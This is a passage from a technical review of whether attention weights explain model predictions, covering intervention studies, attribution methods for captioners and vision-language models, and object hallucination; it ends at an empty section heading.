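Jain and Wallace also argued that attention disagrees with established measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they left the word out, then compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation. On IMDb, attention's correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leaving words out. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

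Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the case convincing. Bastings and Filippova raised the different objection that if gradients are good enough to judge attention by, one might as well use them directly. They preferred such methods for finding the inputs that matter to a prediction, but did not treat them as ground truth and noted that some are unreliable.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether attention and five established methods agree with one another. They used five text datasets and two models, a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer. For DistilBERT, attention's correlations with the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27. The other methods agreed no better with one another, with correlations of 0.003 to 0.29, except for pairs built on the same underlying method. Even two methods that both approximate the Shapley value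 had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.18.

Low agreement is therefore weak evidence against attention in that transformer, because every method would fail the same test. In the LSTM on IMDb, however, the five methods had correlations of 0.56 to 0.94 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.25 with attention. Attention does differ from the other methods there, but they could agree either because they are right or because they share an assumption.

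The order of the unimportant words also affects these correlations. Neely and colleagues show a sentence in which almost every method highlights "technically", yet the average correlation is 0.01. They suggest trying several methods and asking people whether the results fit their intuition. That would help someone choose a readable explanation, but it tests only plausibility, not faithfulness.

Serrano and Smith's result does not depend on gradients being a correct measure of importance. They used gradients only to propose an order for removing attention weights, and they judged every order by how many removals it took to change the model's decision. When one order takes fewer removals than another, the removed weights are a smaller set that the decision depended on, however the order was chosen.

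### Why generating a sequence gives the weights more to do

The single-text classifiers in this dispute process each text once, and the weight on a word depends only on that word's hidden vector and fixed parameters. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argue that such a weight acts as a gate, increasing or reducing a vector's influence according to its own content. An encoder could have much the same effect by making the important vectors larger or by copying the important information into all of them.

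A decoder needs different information at each step of the sequence it writes. To translate "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it needs "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European". The hidden vectors stay the same throughout, so the context vector can shift from one word to another only if the weights change. With even weights, the context vector is the same average at every step, much like the single fixed vector in earlier translation models. The decoder then has to keep track of what it has already translated and find the next piece in that average.

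Vashishth and colleagues made the same changes to models for different tasks, including judging how one sentence relates to another (SNLI) and translating image descriptions between English and German (Multi30k). Some models had equal attention weights throughout training and testing. Others trained normally and received equal or shuffled weights only when tested.

| Task | Ordinary weights | Even, training and test | Even, test only | Shuffled, test only |
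|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, accuracy | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| SNLI, accuracy | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| Multi30k, BLEU | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Changing the weights in a trained translation model destroyed its translations. Training with equal weights from the start recovered much of the quality, presumably because the decoder learned other ways to keep track of its place. Interventions in general can therefore mislead. A model can fail under changed weights because it never learned to handle them, even if another model could do reasonably well without attention.

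The SNLI result has a simpler cause. In this design, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can affect the answer only by setting the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to about the level of guessing among three answers. This shows that the model needs its weights, but not that the word with the largest weight explains the answer.

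Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people usually said they were. Shuffling the weights made most of the maps meaningless, yet accuracy on film reviews fell only from 91 to 84 percent. On a set of simple questions about short stories, accuracy fell from 98 to 24 percent.

Shuffling the weights layer by layer in BERT substantially reduced performance on single texts too, so the distinction between classification and generation does not fully explain the difference. In a transformer, each token has its own query, so the weights determine what information passes between positions. In the translation transformer, shuffling reduced performance most in the decoder's first layer and in the attention from decoder to encoder.

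### Which translated words survive

Average scores do not show which output words depend on the attention weights. In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) tested this one word at a time in a German-to-English model with LSTMs and a single attention step. They changed the weights for one output word, checked whether the model still chose that word, and then restored the original weights so that later words were unaffected.

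They separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, such as "world". Punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker counted as function words.

| Weights used for the word | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with a different top position | 33% | 6% |
| Even | 53% | 11% |
| Top position blocked | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
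| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the top position kept | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest made even | 86% | 86% |

Blocking the position with the most weight changed 85 percent of this model's content words, a much stronger effect than Serrano and Smith found when they blocked one sentence in a classifier. Keeping only that position preserved 83 percent of content words, so it was often nearly sufficient on its own.

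There were still clear failures. In one sentence, the model produced "accessible" with most of its weight on the German equivalent, "verfügbar". It also produced "accessible" when Moradi and colleagues gave "verfügbar" no weight and gave the most to "alle", which means "everyone". The hidden vector for "alle" may have carried some information about its neighbour "verfügbar".

Other words stayed in place because the preceding English words made them likely. "Bit" stayed under at least one of the three changes 88 percent of the time, "course" 87 percent and "states" 73 percent. The end-of-sentence marker stayed 94 percent of the time, so an attention map is a poor way to find out why a translation stopped too early. When all the weights were set to zero, only commas stayed. Most function words therefore depended on the source sentence, but often not on any particular position in it.

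The figures of 68 and 21 percent are lower bounds on how many words have an alternative, since a wider search might find more. However, the test counts a word as unchanged whenever it remains the model's first choice, even if its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30. Jain and Wallace allowed the probability to change by at most 0.01, so the percentages are not directly comparable with their results.

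In captions, the closest parallel is a content word such as "bird", which depends on the photograph more than "of" does. "Water" is also a content word, but after "a body of" it may behave more like "course".

### Training for weights that the output depends on

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned these tests into a score and trained the model to improve it. The score is the share of output words that change under all three interventions: blocking the top position, making the weights equal and shuffling them.

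A count of changed words gives backpropagation nothing smooth to work with, so they added a term based on probability:

$$-\log p(y\mid\alpha)+\sum_k\lambda_k\log p(\hat y\mid\alpha^{(k)})$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the correct word $y$. In the second, $\hat y$ is the word the model chose with its own weights, and $\alpha^{(k)}$ is one of the three altered sets. Lowering the loss makes the original choice less probable when the weights are altered. Training with both parts from the start went poorly because the model had not yet learned which words to choose. Moradi and colleagues therefore first trained it with the ordinary loss alone, then added the second part. They also limited the penalty for each word.

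| Training | Czech–English, content | Czech–English, function | German–English, content | German–English, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 33% | 76% | 32% |
| Rewarding concentrated weights | 73% | 33% | 76% | 33% |
| Penalizing the original word under altered weights | 89% | 82% | 89% | 86% |

Translation quality, measured by BLEU, rose from 19.68 to 20.4 for Czech and from 24.85 to 25.21 for German, compared with models that had the same amount of extra training. The ordinary German model translated "es ist alles hier" as "it's all right", while the model trained with the extra term wrote "it's all here". Changing the ordinary model's attention weights did not affect its mistake. The example fits Moradi and colleagues' suggestion that the extra term keeps the decoder from relying too much on what usually comes next in English.

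In the German model, a reward for concentrating the weights on fewer words roughly halved their normalized entropy, a measure of how widely they spread, from 0.29 to 0.14, but barely changed the faithfulness score. The model with the better score had slightly more spread-out weights, with an entropy of 0.32. A sharp heat map is therefore not evidence that the output depends on the highlighted position.

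The improvement comes partly from training on the test, since training and testing use the same three interventions. But some of it carried over to an intervention not used in training. A Czech model trained only against shuffled weights changed 97 percent of its function words when given even weights, up from 48 percent. The new maps also describe the retrained model, so they cannot explain a word that the original model wrote.

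The retrained model may depend more on the top position, or it may simply have become sensitive to any unfamiliar weights. The score cannot distinguish between these explanations because all three interventions disturb the top position. The 2019 test that kept the top weight and made the others equal would help. If the retrained model still wrote the same words under that change, but lost them when the top position was blocked, its maps would be better evidence of where each word came from.

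## How to correct the weights or replace them

Someone who wants to explain a caption usually cannot change the model, but several methods compute a better map without changing it. Some combine the model's attention weights or multiply them by gradients. Others do not use the weights and instead measure how a word's probability changes when the image changes.

### Combining the layers

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to account for the way each layer mixes tokens. The method averages the attention matrices of the heads in each layer, then multiplies the averages across layers.

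Take two image tokens, a bird followed by a patch of sky, in a model where tokens can only read from themselves and earlier tokens. The sky token puts 0.8 of its weight on the bird in the first layer and 0.1 in the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.82&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

The second layer's weights alone would trace 10 percent of the sky token's content to the bird. The product traces 82 percent.

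The sky token also keeps its old content from layer to layer. Rollout usually allows for this by averaging each matrix with the identity matrix, as if half of every vector stayed in place:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.43&0.57\end{pmatrix}$$

Now the bird's share is 43 percent. The one-half is an assumption, not a measurement, and here it nearly halves the answer.

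Rollout also compounds attention sinks. In a decoder-only model the first token can attend only to itself, so any share of the attribution that reaches it stays there. If every later token placed half of its attention weight on the first token in each of 36 layers, rollout would attribute all but 0.003 percent of a word to the first token.

In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) tested several methods on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, using questions about photographs. Removing up to 15 percent of the patches in rollout's order left the model's confidence in its answer at 0.945 on average, on a scale where the original photograph scores 1 and a blurred one 0. Removing them in the order given by raw attention, averaged over layers, lowered it to 0.813. Rollout's order reduced confidence less, so rollout did worse than the weights it was meant to improve. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, it was close to random.

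### Multiplying by gradients

The gradient of a word's logit with respect to an attention weight is the change in the logit per unit of weight. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates how much a position adds to the word's logit. In the four-region example, the gradients are the scores of the regions' vectors for "bird", so the products are the regions' contributions, such as 1.20 for the bird and 0.02 for the empty corner. To make a map, researchers usually keep the positive products and sum them over heads and layers. This takes one extra backward pass through the model, and the software has to store the weights and their gradients.

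Chefer and colleagues (2021) combined gradients with rollout's idea of following information through the layers. As Wahba and colleagues write the method out, each layer's weights are first multiplied by their gradients, summed over heads and stripped of negative values, which gives a matrix $\bar A^{\ell}$. A relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity and grows layer by layer:

$$R^{\ell}=R^{\ell-1}+\bar A^{\ell}R^{\ell-1}$$

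The map is the row of the final matrix for the position producing the word. Connections that don't support the word drop out, which should make sinks less of a problem. But the method seems to accumulate noise in deep models. When Shen ran it through all the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, its maps had a correlation of −0.153 with maps of where people looked. Using only the last 12 layers raised the correlation to 0.171 and improved the deletion score from 0.943 to 0.802, which was only slightly better than the score for raw attention.

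### Methods built for captioners

A captioner needs no attention weights to have a map. Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2017), used a model that reads 64 image positions into an LSTM, row by row, and writes the caption from the resulting state. To score position $i$ for the word $w$, they gave the model that position's vector alone, kept the earlier words of the caption, and computed

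$$\text{Loss}(t,i,w)=\log\frac{1}{q_i(y_t=w)}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability the model now gives the word. A low loss means that this one position is nearly sufficient for the word. The 64 runs fit in a single batch, and they need no gradients.

On the human captions of Flickr30k Entities, these maps had an attention correctness of 0.473, compared with 0.433 for the 2015 captioner after training on marked regions. The two systems used different image networks, so not all of the gain is due to the method. The brightest point fell inside the right box 50.1 percent of the time, barely more often than always choosing the centre of the photograph, which was right 49.2 percent of the time.

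The method is less reliable for predictable words. Almost any position appears sufficient to predict "water" after "a body of", and rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 then exaggerates the small differences between positions. Ramanishka and colleagues say this rescaling is why words like "a" and "is" sometimes have concentrated maps.

*Explain and Improve* (2020) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to captioners with attention. LRP starts with the word's logit as the total relevance and passes it back through the network. It divides each unit's relevance among the unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. If inputs of 3 and 1 produced a unit's value and the unit holds 8 points of relevance, the inputs get 6 and 2. The earlier words of the caption also receive relevance, which makes LRP useful for a word like "water". In transformers, simple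 versions of LRP don't preserve the total at the softmax. Shen describes a later variant, AttnLRP, that avoids this by passing relevance only through the value vectors.

Cornia and colleagues took gradients with respect to the image instead of the attention weights, in three ways. Saliency is the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back. Integrated gradients follows the word's score $S$ from a blank input $x_0$ to the real input $x$:

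$$(x-x_0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\big(x_0+u(x-x_0)\big)\,du$$

The integral helps when the score has levelled off. If a bird is clearly visible, the model may give "bird" a probability so close to 1 that the gradient at the full photograph is almost zero, even though the score rose steeply along the path to it. Computing the integral takes many backward passes, while the other two take one.

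The choice of method changed which captioner looked best at attending to the object it was naming:

| Captioner, with detected regions | Saliency | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 75.0 | 67.0 | 79.2 |
| SMArT | 79.8 | 72.3 | 80.7 |
| *M²* Transformer | 80.2 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

The *M²* Transformer ranks first at grounding nouns under saliency and last under integrated gradients, so a captioner's grounding score depends partly on the explanation method.

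### WISH: estimating a knockout from gradients

Attention knockout is a more direct test than any of these maps, but running it separately on a thousand heads is slow. WISH, which Wahba and colleagues published in November 2026, uses gradients to estimate the effect of knockout.

Let $A_j$ be a head's weight on token $j$ in the row that produces the word, $G_j$ the gradient of the word's logit with respect to that weight, and $\bar G=\sum_k A_kG_k$ the average gradient under the current weights. Blocking a set $R$ of image tokens lowers the logit by about

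$$\Delta(R)\approx\frac{\sum_{j\in R}A_j\,(G_j-\bar G)}{1-\sum_{j\in R}A_j}$$

The softmax redistributes the blocked tokens' weight to the remaining tokens, so blocking a token hurts the word's prediction only if the token's vector contributed more to it than the average. The formula subtracts $\bar G$ for this reason. It then divides by the weight left after blocking, because the remaining weights all grow by the same factor until they sum to one again.

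For the bird in the four-region example, the weight is 0.3995, the gradient is 3 and the average gradient is 1.0985:

$$\frac{0.3995\times(3-1.0985)}{1-0.3995}=\frac{0.7596}{0.6005}=1.26$$

This is exactly how much the logit falls when we block the bird and recompute everything. The formula gives −0.70 for the empty corner, which also matches the recomputed result. Weight times gradient gave the corner 0.02 because it ignores the effect the corner's weight could have if moved to other regions. The numerator, 0.76, is also the push that training would give the bird's alignment score.

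The estimate is exact here because the example's read-out is linear. It was also very nearly exact in six real VLMs. Wahba and colleagues ranked the heads by the estimate and by actual knockouts for each of about a thousand object words per model, and the typical correlation between the two rankings was above 0.999.

Both rankings use a layer logit, which comes from applying the model's output step to the word's vector right after the head's layer. The estimate therefore covers a head's effect on the word at that layer, but not how later layers use or undo that effect.

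To score a head, WISH blocks only the image tokens whose term in the numerator is positive. Otherwise, a head that gets strong evidence from the bird and counterevidence from the background could score near zero. In the four-region example, only the bird's term is positive, so the head's score would be 1.26. WISH then ranks the heads by score and keeps those above the point where the scores stop dropping steeply and level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption from LLaVA-1.5-7B, this kept 71 of 1,024 heads. The average for object words in captions ranged from 57 to 71 heads across the models.

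The map is built from each selected head's positive gradients, without the attention weights. The method smooths the gradients by replacing every cell with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, then combines the heads with another median that gives higher-ranked heads more influence. Leaving out the attention weights keeps sinks from dominating the map, but it also means that a bright patch marks a place where extra attention would have helped the word, and a head may have put almost no weight there.

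### How WISH compares with attention, TAM and DEX-AR

Wahba and colleagues compared WISH with two other recent methods for single words. DEX-AR adds up positive attention gradients over all layers, giving more weight to heads whose strongest gradient on the image exceeds their strongest gradient on the text. TAM measures how strongly each image token's final vector points towards the word, without using attention weights or gradients. It then subtracts an estimate of interference from earlier tokens and filters the result. No later layer uses those final vectors, so they cannot affect the word. TAM is therefore a good way to find the object, because it finds image tokens that resemble the word's meaning, but it gives weaker evidence of what the model used.

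The table averages the results over the six VLMs. The deletion columns show the mean fall in log probability as the test covers more of the photograph, and a larger fall is better. In the last column, 100 percent would mean a perfect match between the map and the object's outline.

| Method | Deletion, single object words | Deletion, whole captions | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, all heads | 1.61 | 0.81 | 16% |
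| Attention × gradient | 1.77 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Chefer and colleagues' propagation | 1.52 | 0.83 | 14% |
| DEX-AR | 1.89 | 0.80 | 23% |
| TAM | 1.92 | 0.77 | 29% |
| WISH | 2.21 | 0.94 | 37% |

WISH had the best deletion score for single words in every model. For whole captions, summed raw attention did about as well as every method except WISH, so the added complexity of the other methods helped little. The overlap column mostly measures plausibility, and some of WISH's lead in it comes from its 3 by 3 smoothing filter. Without the filter, WISH's overlap fell from 37 to 29 percent, but its deletion score fell only from 2.21 to 2.03.

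With insertion tests included, WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons. DEX-AR did better on deletion tests for single class names in three models. It also did better in GLM-4.6V-Flash on short answers to questions and on deletion tests for captions. On average, TAM placed slightly more of its map inside the object.

A blocking experiment supports the head selection independently of how the maps look. Blocking the selected heads from the whole image lowered the log probability of object words in COCO captions by 0.53 to 1.75, while blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. Wahba and colleagues also picked heads by how much weight they put on the named object, using its true outline. Blocking those heads had, on average, at most 37 percent of the effect of blocking the selected heads. Maps built from them overlapped the object no better than maps from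 random heads.

This fits poorly with Park and colleagues' result that heads with the most weight on the correct object were essential for drawing boxes. But Park and colleagues ranked heads over many images and switched them off completely, while Wahba and colleagues picked heads separately for each word. The two studies also used different tasks. For captions, it is safer to choose heads by their estimated effect on the word.

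### Maps for "a" that mark the next object

In a caption about a woman who "leads a horse", WISH's map for the "a" before "horse" already covers the horse. Wahba and colleagues call this look-ahead grounding and tested it by deletion on 2,984 nouns that follow small words such as "a", "on" or "three".

Covering the regions marked for a noun's own small word lowered the noun's log probability by 0.52 more than covering those marked for the caption's other small words, which makes the noun's probability about 40 percent lower. Raw attention maps also showed the effect, with a difference of 0.34. Rescaling, which Ramanishka and colleagues used to explain concentrated maps of "a", cannot produce this result because the test uses only the ranking of the cells. Covering the same regions also affected the small word's probability.

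The overlap with the upcoming object was only 2.7 percentage points higher than with other objects in the caption, so the maps are far from clean outlines. The effect need not mean that the model has already selected "horse" when it writes "a", because choosing between "a", "two" and "some" also requires information about what comes next. A bright object on the map for "a" is therefore no reason to suspect a bug, and the same effect may explain why Cornia and colleagues' captioner attended to the skis one word early.

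### Searching for the regions a word needs

EAGLE, the method of Chen and colleagues, treats the model as a black box. It runs the search described earlier, for regions that are both sufficient and necessary for a word $w$, over about 64 patches that follow the edges of things. The aim is a set $S$ that makes

$$F(S)=p(w\mid S)+1-p(w\mid V\setminus S)$$

as large as possible. Here $V$ is the full set of patches. The search starts with nothing, tries each patch, keeps the one that raises $F$ most, and repeats until it has ranked them all. That takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials, each with two runs of the model.

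On object words in COCO captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with TAM and with iGOS++, which uses gradients to adjust a mask over the image:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Peak inside the object's box | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 54% | 5 s |
| iGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67% | 53 s |
| EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 78% | 436 s |

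EAGLE searches for almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure, so it should score best in those two columns. The share of peaks inside the box is more independent of that search, though it measures plausibility.

Wahba and colleagues compared EAGLE with WISH on 150 photographs. EAGLE did better on insertion in all six models, and WISH did better on deletion in five. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the brightest point of EAGLE's map was on the object for 68 percent of words, compared with 38 percent for WISH. The brightest point of a WISH map is therefore not a reliable guide to the object's location, although the map as a whole matched the object better than EAGLE's did.

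Results for one method can also differ between papers. Chen and colleagues found that TAM's peak was inside the box for only 18 percent of words in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Wahba and colleagues found that TAM overlapped with the object more in that model than in any other they tested. The difference in measures is probably too small to explain this, so the two groups may have run TAM differently.

EAGLE's ranking also helps to separate words that depend on the image from words that follow from the earlier text. The obvious check is to compare the word's probability with and without the photograph. But the probability can rise and then fall again as patches are added, and the comparison misses that. Chen and colleagues instead add the patches in ranked order and sum how far the probability stands above its lowest point:

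$$I=\sum_{r}\Big(p_r-\min_j p_j\Big)$$

Suppose the probability of "bird" goes 0.30, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 as four patches are added, and that of "water" goes 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.91. Summing each word's differences from its first value gives "bird" a score of 0.80 and "water" a score of 0.04, even though "bird" ends where it began. The sum grows with the number of patches, so scores are comparable only when that number is the same.

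A low score means that the image hardly matters once the earlier words are fixed. But the model may have written "a body of" because it detected the lake, in which case "water" depends on the photograph through those earlier words.

### Maps for a whole answer

GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, produces one map for an answer of several sentences. It multiplies attention by positive gradients, gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are large, and carries relevance through the layers in a way similar to Chefer and colleagues' method. Later layers count for more. With Shen's setting, a layer gets about 7.4 times the built-in weight of one ten layers below. GLIMPSE then averages the token maps, giving more weight to tokens that the model was confident about and that relate to the question.

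In tests on Qwen2.5-VL-32B that used questions rather than captions, GLIMPSE had a deletion score of 0.718, close to the 0.707 for maps of where people looked. Its correlation with those maps was 0.250. Without the preference for later layers, the correlation fell to −0.167, so the method depends heavily on a setting that Shen chose based on its results.

Weighting each token's map by confidence has a drawback for debugging. When the model wrongly mentioned noodles in a photograph of dishes, GLIMPSE gave that low-confidence token little weight, so its map contributed little to the combined one. The token's own map is more useful for investigating such an error.

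### Choosing a method

For single words in a caption, WISH is a good default if the weights and gradients are available. EAGLE is slower but worth using for a few important words, or when one can only submit images and read probabilities. Neither method works with a service that returns only text.

In a model like Qwen3.5-9B, where most layers compute no softmax attention, every attention-based method covers only part of the computation. Removing image regions or taking gradients with respect to the image covers all of it. Wahba and colleagues measured the times below for one word in Qwen3-VL-8B.

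| Method | Cost | Access needed | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | One forward pass | Attention weights in every layer | Many attention paths lead from the word to this place |
| Attention × gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Weights and gradients | The place adds to the logit through attention, to a first approximation |
| Chefer and colleagues' propagation | One forward and one backward pass | Weights and gradients in every layer | Supporting attention paths lead here |
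| LRP | One forward and one backward pass with special rules | All internal values | The place receives a large share of the logit |
| Integrated gradients | Many backward passes | Gradients with respect to the image | The place accounts for much of the rise from a blank input |
| One region at a time | One short run per region, in a batch | Image vectors and word probabilities | The region is nearly sufficient alone |
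| TAM | 47 ms | Final vectors and output matrix | The image token resembles the word |
| DEX-AR | 123 ms | Attention gradients | More attention here would help the word |
| WISH | 67 ms | Weights, gradients and layer logits | More attention here would help, in heads that affect the word |
| EAGLE | 188 s | Word probabilities only | The patch is in a small set that is sufficient and necessary |
| GLIMPSE | One backward pass per token of the answer | Weights and gradients in every layer | Supporting attention paths lead here from the answer's confident, relevant tokens |

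## What a map can show about a wrong word

Xu and colleagues printed attention maps for wrong captions, including "A woman holding a clock in her hand" and "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". They wrote that such maps help people "get an intuition as to why those mistakes were made". Their hard-attention captioner described the same two photographs as showing a donut in the woman's hand and a remote control in the man's. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the intuitions people get from the maps are correct.

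### Where the map falls under each cause

Suppose the woman is holding a donut. Several things could have led the captioner to write "clock":

| Cause of the word "clock" | Where the map is likely to be bright |
|---|---|
| The weight fell on something else, such as a clock on the wall | On the wall clock |
| The weight fell on the donut, but the model misidentified it | On the donut |
| The earlier words made "clock" likely | Anywhere, including on the donut |

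A map that highlights the donut makes the first cause less likely but does not rule out the other two. A map that highlights the wall clock does not identify the cause either, since the model produces a map even when the earlier words determine the wrong word.

Some invented numbers show why an attention map focused on the donut is ambiguous. In both columns, the donut's region has 80 percent of the attention weight, and a word's logit is the sum of the contributions to it.

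| | Misidentified donut | Earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| Donut's region adds to "clock" | 3 | 2 |
| Donut's region adds to "donut" | 2 | 3 |
| Everything else adds to "clock" | 1 | 3 |
| Everything else adds to "donut" | 1 | 1 |
| Lead of "clock" over "donut" | 1 | 1 |
| Lead after covering the donut | 0 | 2 |

The maps are identical, and covering the donut lowers the logit for "clock" in both columns. But the lead of "clock" over the correct word disappears if the model misidentified the donut and grows if the donut was evidence against "clock". Recording the correct word's logit as well is therefore useful when testing a wrong word.

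### Hallucinated objects and earlier words

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often the captioning models of that time named objects that were not in the photograph. Their measure, CHAIR, looks for 80 kinds of object in each caption and counts an object as hallucinated if people neither outlined it in the photograph nor mentioned it in their own captions. One version gives the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. If a caption mentions broccoli and a fork but only the broccoli is there, that share is half. The other version gives the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object. Researchers still use both versions, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies them to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

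In the 2018 tests, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions named an absent object. Captioners with attention did better than those without it, but Rohrbach and colleagues found that the weights themselves were only a small part of the reason. They took one captioner apart step by step:

| Version of the captioner | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| Complete | 10.8% |
| Attention replaced by a plain average of the regions | 14.2% |
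| Separate regions also removed from the input | 25.7% |

Giving every region the same weight added 3.4 percentage points, and losing the separate regions added another 11.5. In this captioner, the contents of the hidden vectors mattered more than how the weights were spread over them.

To look for the source of the errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two other models, one to predict objects from the photograph alone and one to predict the next word from the earlier words alone. For a photograph that a captioner described as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the image model's top predictions were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The language model's top predictions for the last word were fork, spoon and bowl. The hallucinated fork therefore fits the earlier words better than it fits the picture. The versions of the captioner that hallucinated more also made errors that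 agreed more with the language model.

The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and other patterns in the data suggest that the picture may also play a role. The word "kitchen" often came before a hallucinated sink, but captioners also tended to hallucinate laptops in photographs of cats. A cat in the picture could make "laptop" likely regardless of the earlier words. On average, a hallucinated object was the sixth word in a caption of about nine words, which Rohrbach and colleagues took as a sign that earlier words had triggered it. They gave no comparable figure for correctly named objects, which may also come late.

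They also prevented one captioner from naming absent objects and compared its new captions with the originals. The words after the original's hallucinated object differed 47.3 percent of the time. One false object could lead to another. For example, a false cat could lead to a false chair. When a caption has several wrong words, the first is therefore the best one to investigate.

Training can make hallucination more common. Training a captioner to maximize CIDEr raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4 to 13.6 percent.

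### Attention on the right region, with a wrong answer

Current models often attend to the relevant part of an image and still answer wrongly. Liu et al. studied this with questions for which people had marked the evidence in the image. They scored each group of tokens by dividing its average attention weight by the average over all input tokens, so a score of 0.6 means that tokens in the group get, on average, 60 percent of the overall average. In the deeper layers of several vision-language models, the marked evidence scored well above the rest of the image, even for questions the model got wrong.

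To find the layers that locate evidence best, they calculated how often a randomly chosen evidence patch had more attention weight than a randomly chosen patch from elsewhere in the image. Chance would give 50 percent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 59 percent for the first half of the layers and 80 percent for the second half. Their full method, which uses the best tenth of the layers and smooths the map, reached 85 percent.

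They then used the map to change the image, keeping the brightness of areas with high attention and darkening the rest by up to half. The model answered the question again from the new image. Across eight VLMs and four sets of questions, mostly about text in documents and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average and by 11.1 at most. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed that share by less than one point in either direction.

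For technical reasons, Liu et al. made the highlighted images for the LLaVA and InternVL models with attention from Qwen2.5-VL, so the largest gain, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is not evidence about that model's own attention. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained 5.5 points on average, so the overall result holds without maps from another model.

These results show that an attention map can be on the right region even when the answer is wrong, but they don't show what went wrong afterwards. In one example, the model attended to the right region but wrongly connected "logitech" with "nano receiver". Liu et al. suggest that the two terms often occur together in the training text. If so, the error came from a word association the model learned in training.

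*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used maps to sort the errors models make when comparing two nearly identical images. In some examples, the model put almost no attention on the place where the images differed and apparently guessed. In others, it attended to that place but described the difference wrongly. A map can distinguish these two patterns, unless earlier tokens had already taken information from that place.

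### Sharp maps and correct answers

People may also trust an answer more when its map has one tight bright patch. Mann and colleagues tested this on 3,090 questions and found almost no correlation between a map's sharpness and the answer's correctness, whether they measured sharpness by the number of separate bright patches or by the entropy of the weights. Yet masking the patches with the most attention lowered accuracy.

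Both results can be true because they measure different things. Masking measures how accuracy on the same questions changes when part of the image is hidden, while the correlation measures whether the model is right more often on questions with sharper maps. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about single objects, with sharp maps, and 50 about whole scenes, with diffuse maps. It gets 40 right in each group, so sharpness has no correlation with correctness. If masking the brightest patches reduces this to 35 in each group, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

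LLaVA-1.5's attention was scattered for about 22 percent of its correct answers, mostly on questions about the background, such as whether it was a rainy day. In about 15 percent of the errors that Mann and colleagues examined, the attention formed a single tight patch on the relevant object. For example, when asked whether there was a chair, the model attended only to the chair and answered "no".

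PaliGemma made a similar mistake when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was sharply focused on the dog, but it answered "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Mann and colleagues applied the model's output step to the hidden vectors of each layer to see which answer they supported. Support for "yes" grew over the first ten layers and then fell, so the model lost the right answer partway through the computation, which an attention map cannot show.

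The sharpness measures ignore where the bright patch is. A tight patch on the wrong object scores as sharp as one on the right object, so the near-zero correlation does not mean that the location of attention is uninformative. A network trained on LLaVA-1.5's complete maps from all 32 layers predicted correctness to some extent, giving a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one 73 percent of the time.

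Other signals worked better. The table uses the same measure, where 50 percent is chance, for yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the map | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Model's probability for its answer | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| Classifier trained on hidden vectors | 96% | 74% | 97% |

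The classifier needs access to the model and a set of questions with known answers. Agreement needs neither, but it requires ten runs. The ranking also depends on the task. On two other sets of questions, PaliGemma's own probability predicted correctness better than the classifier did.

### When a model writes that it is checking the image

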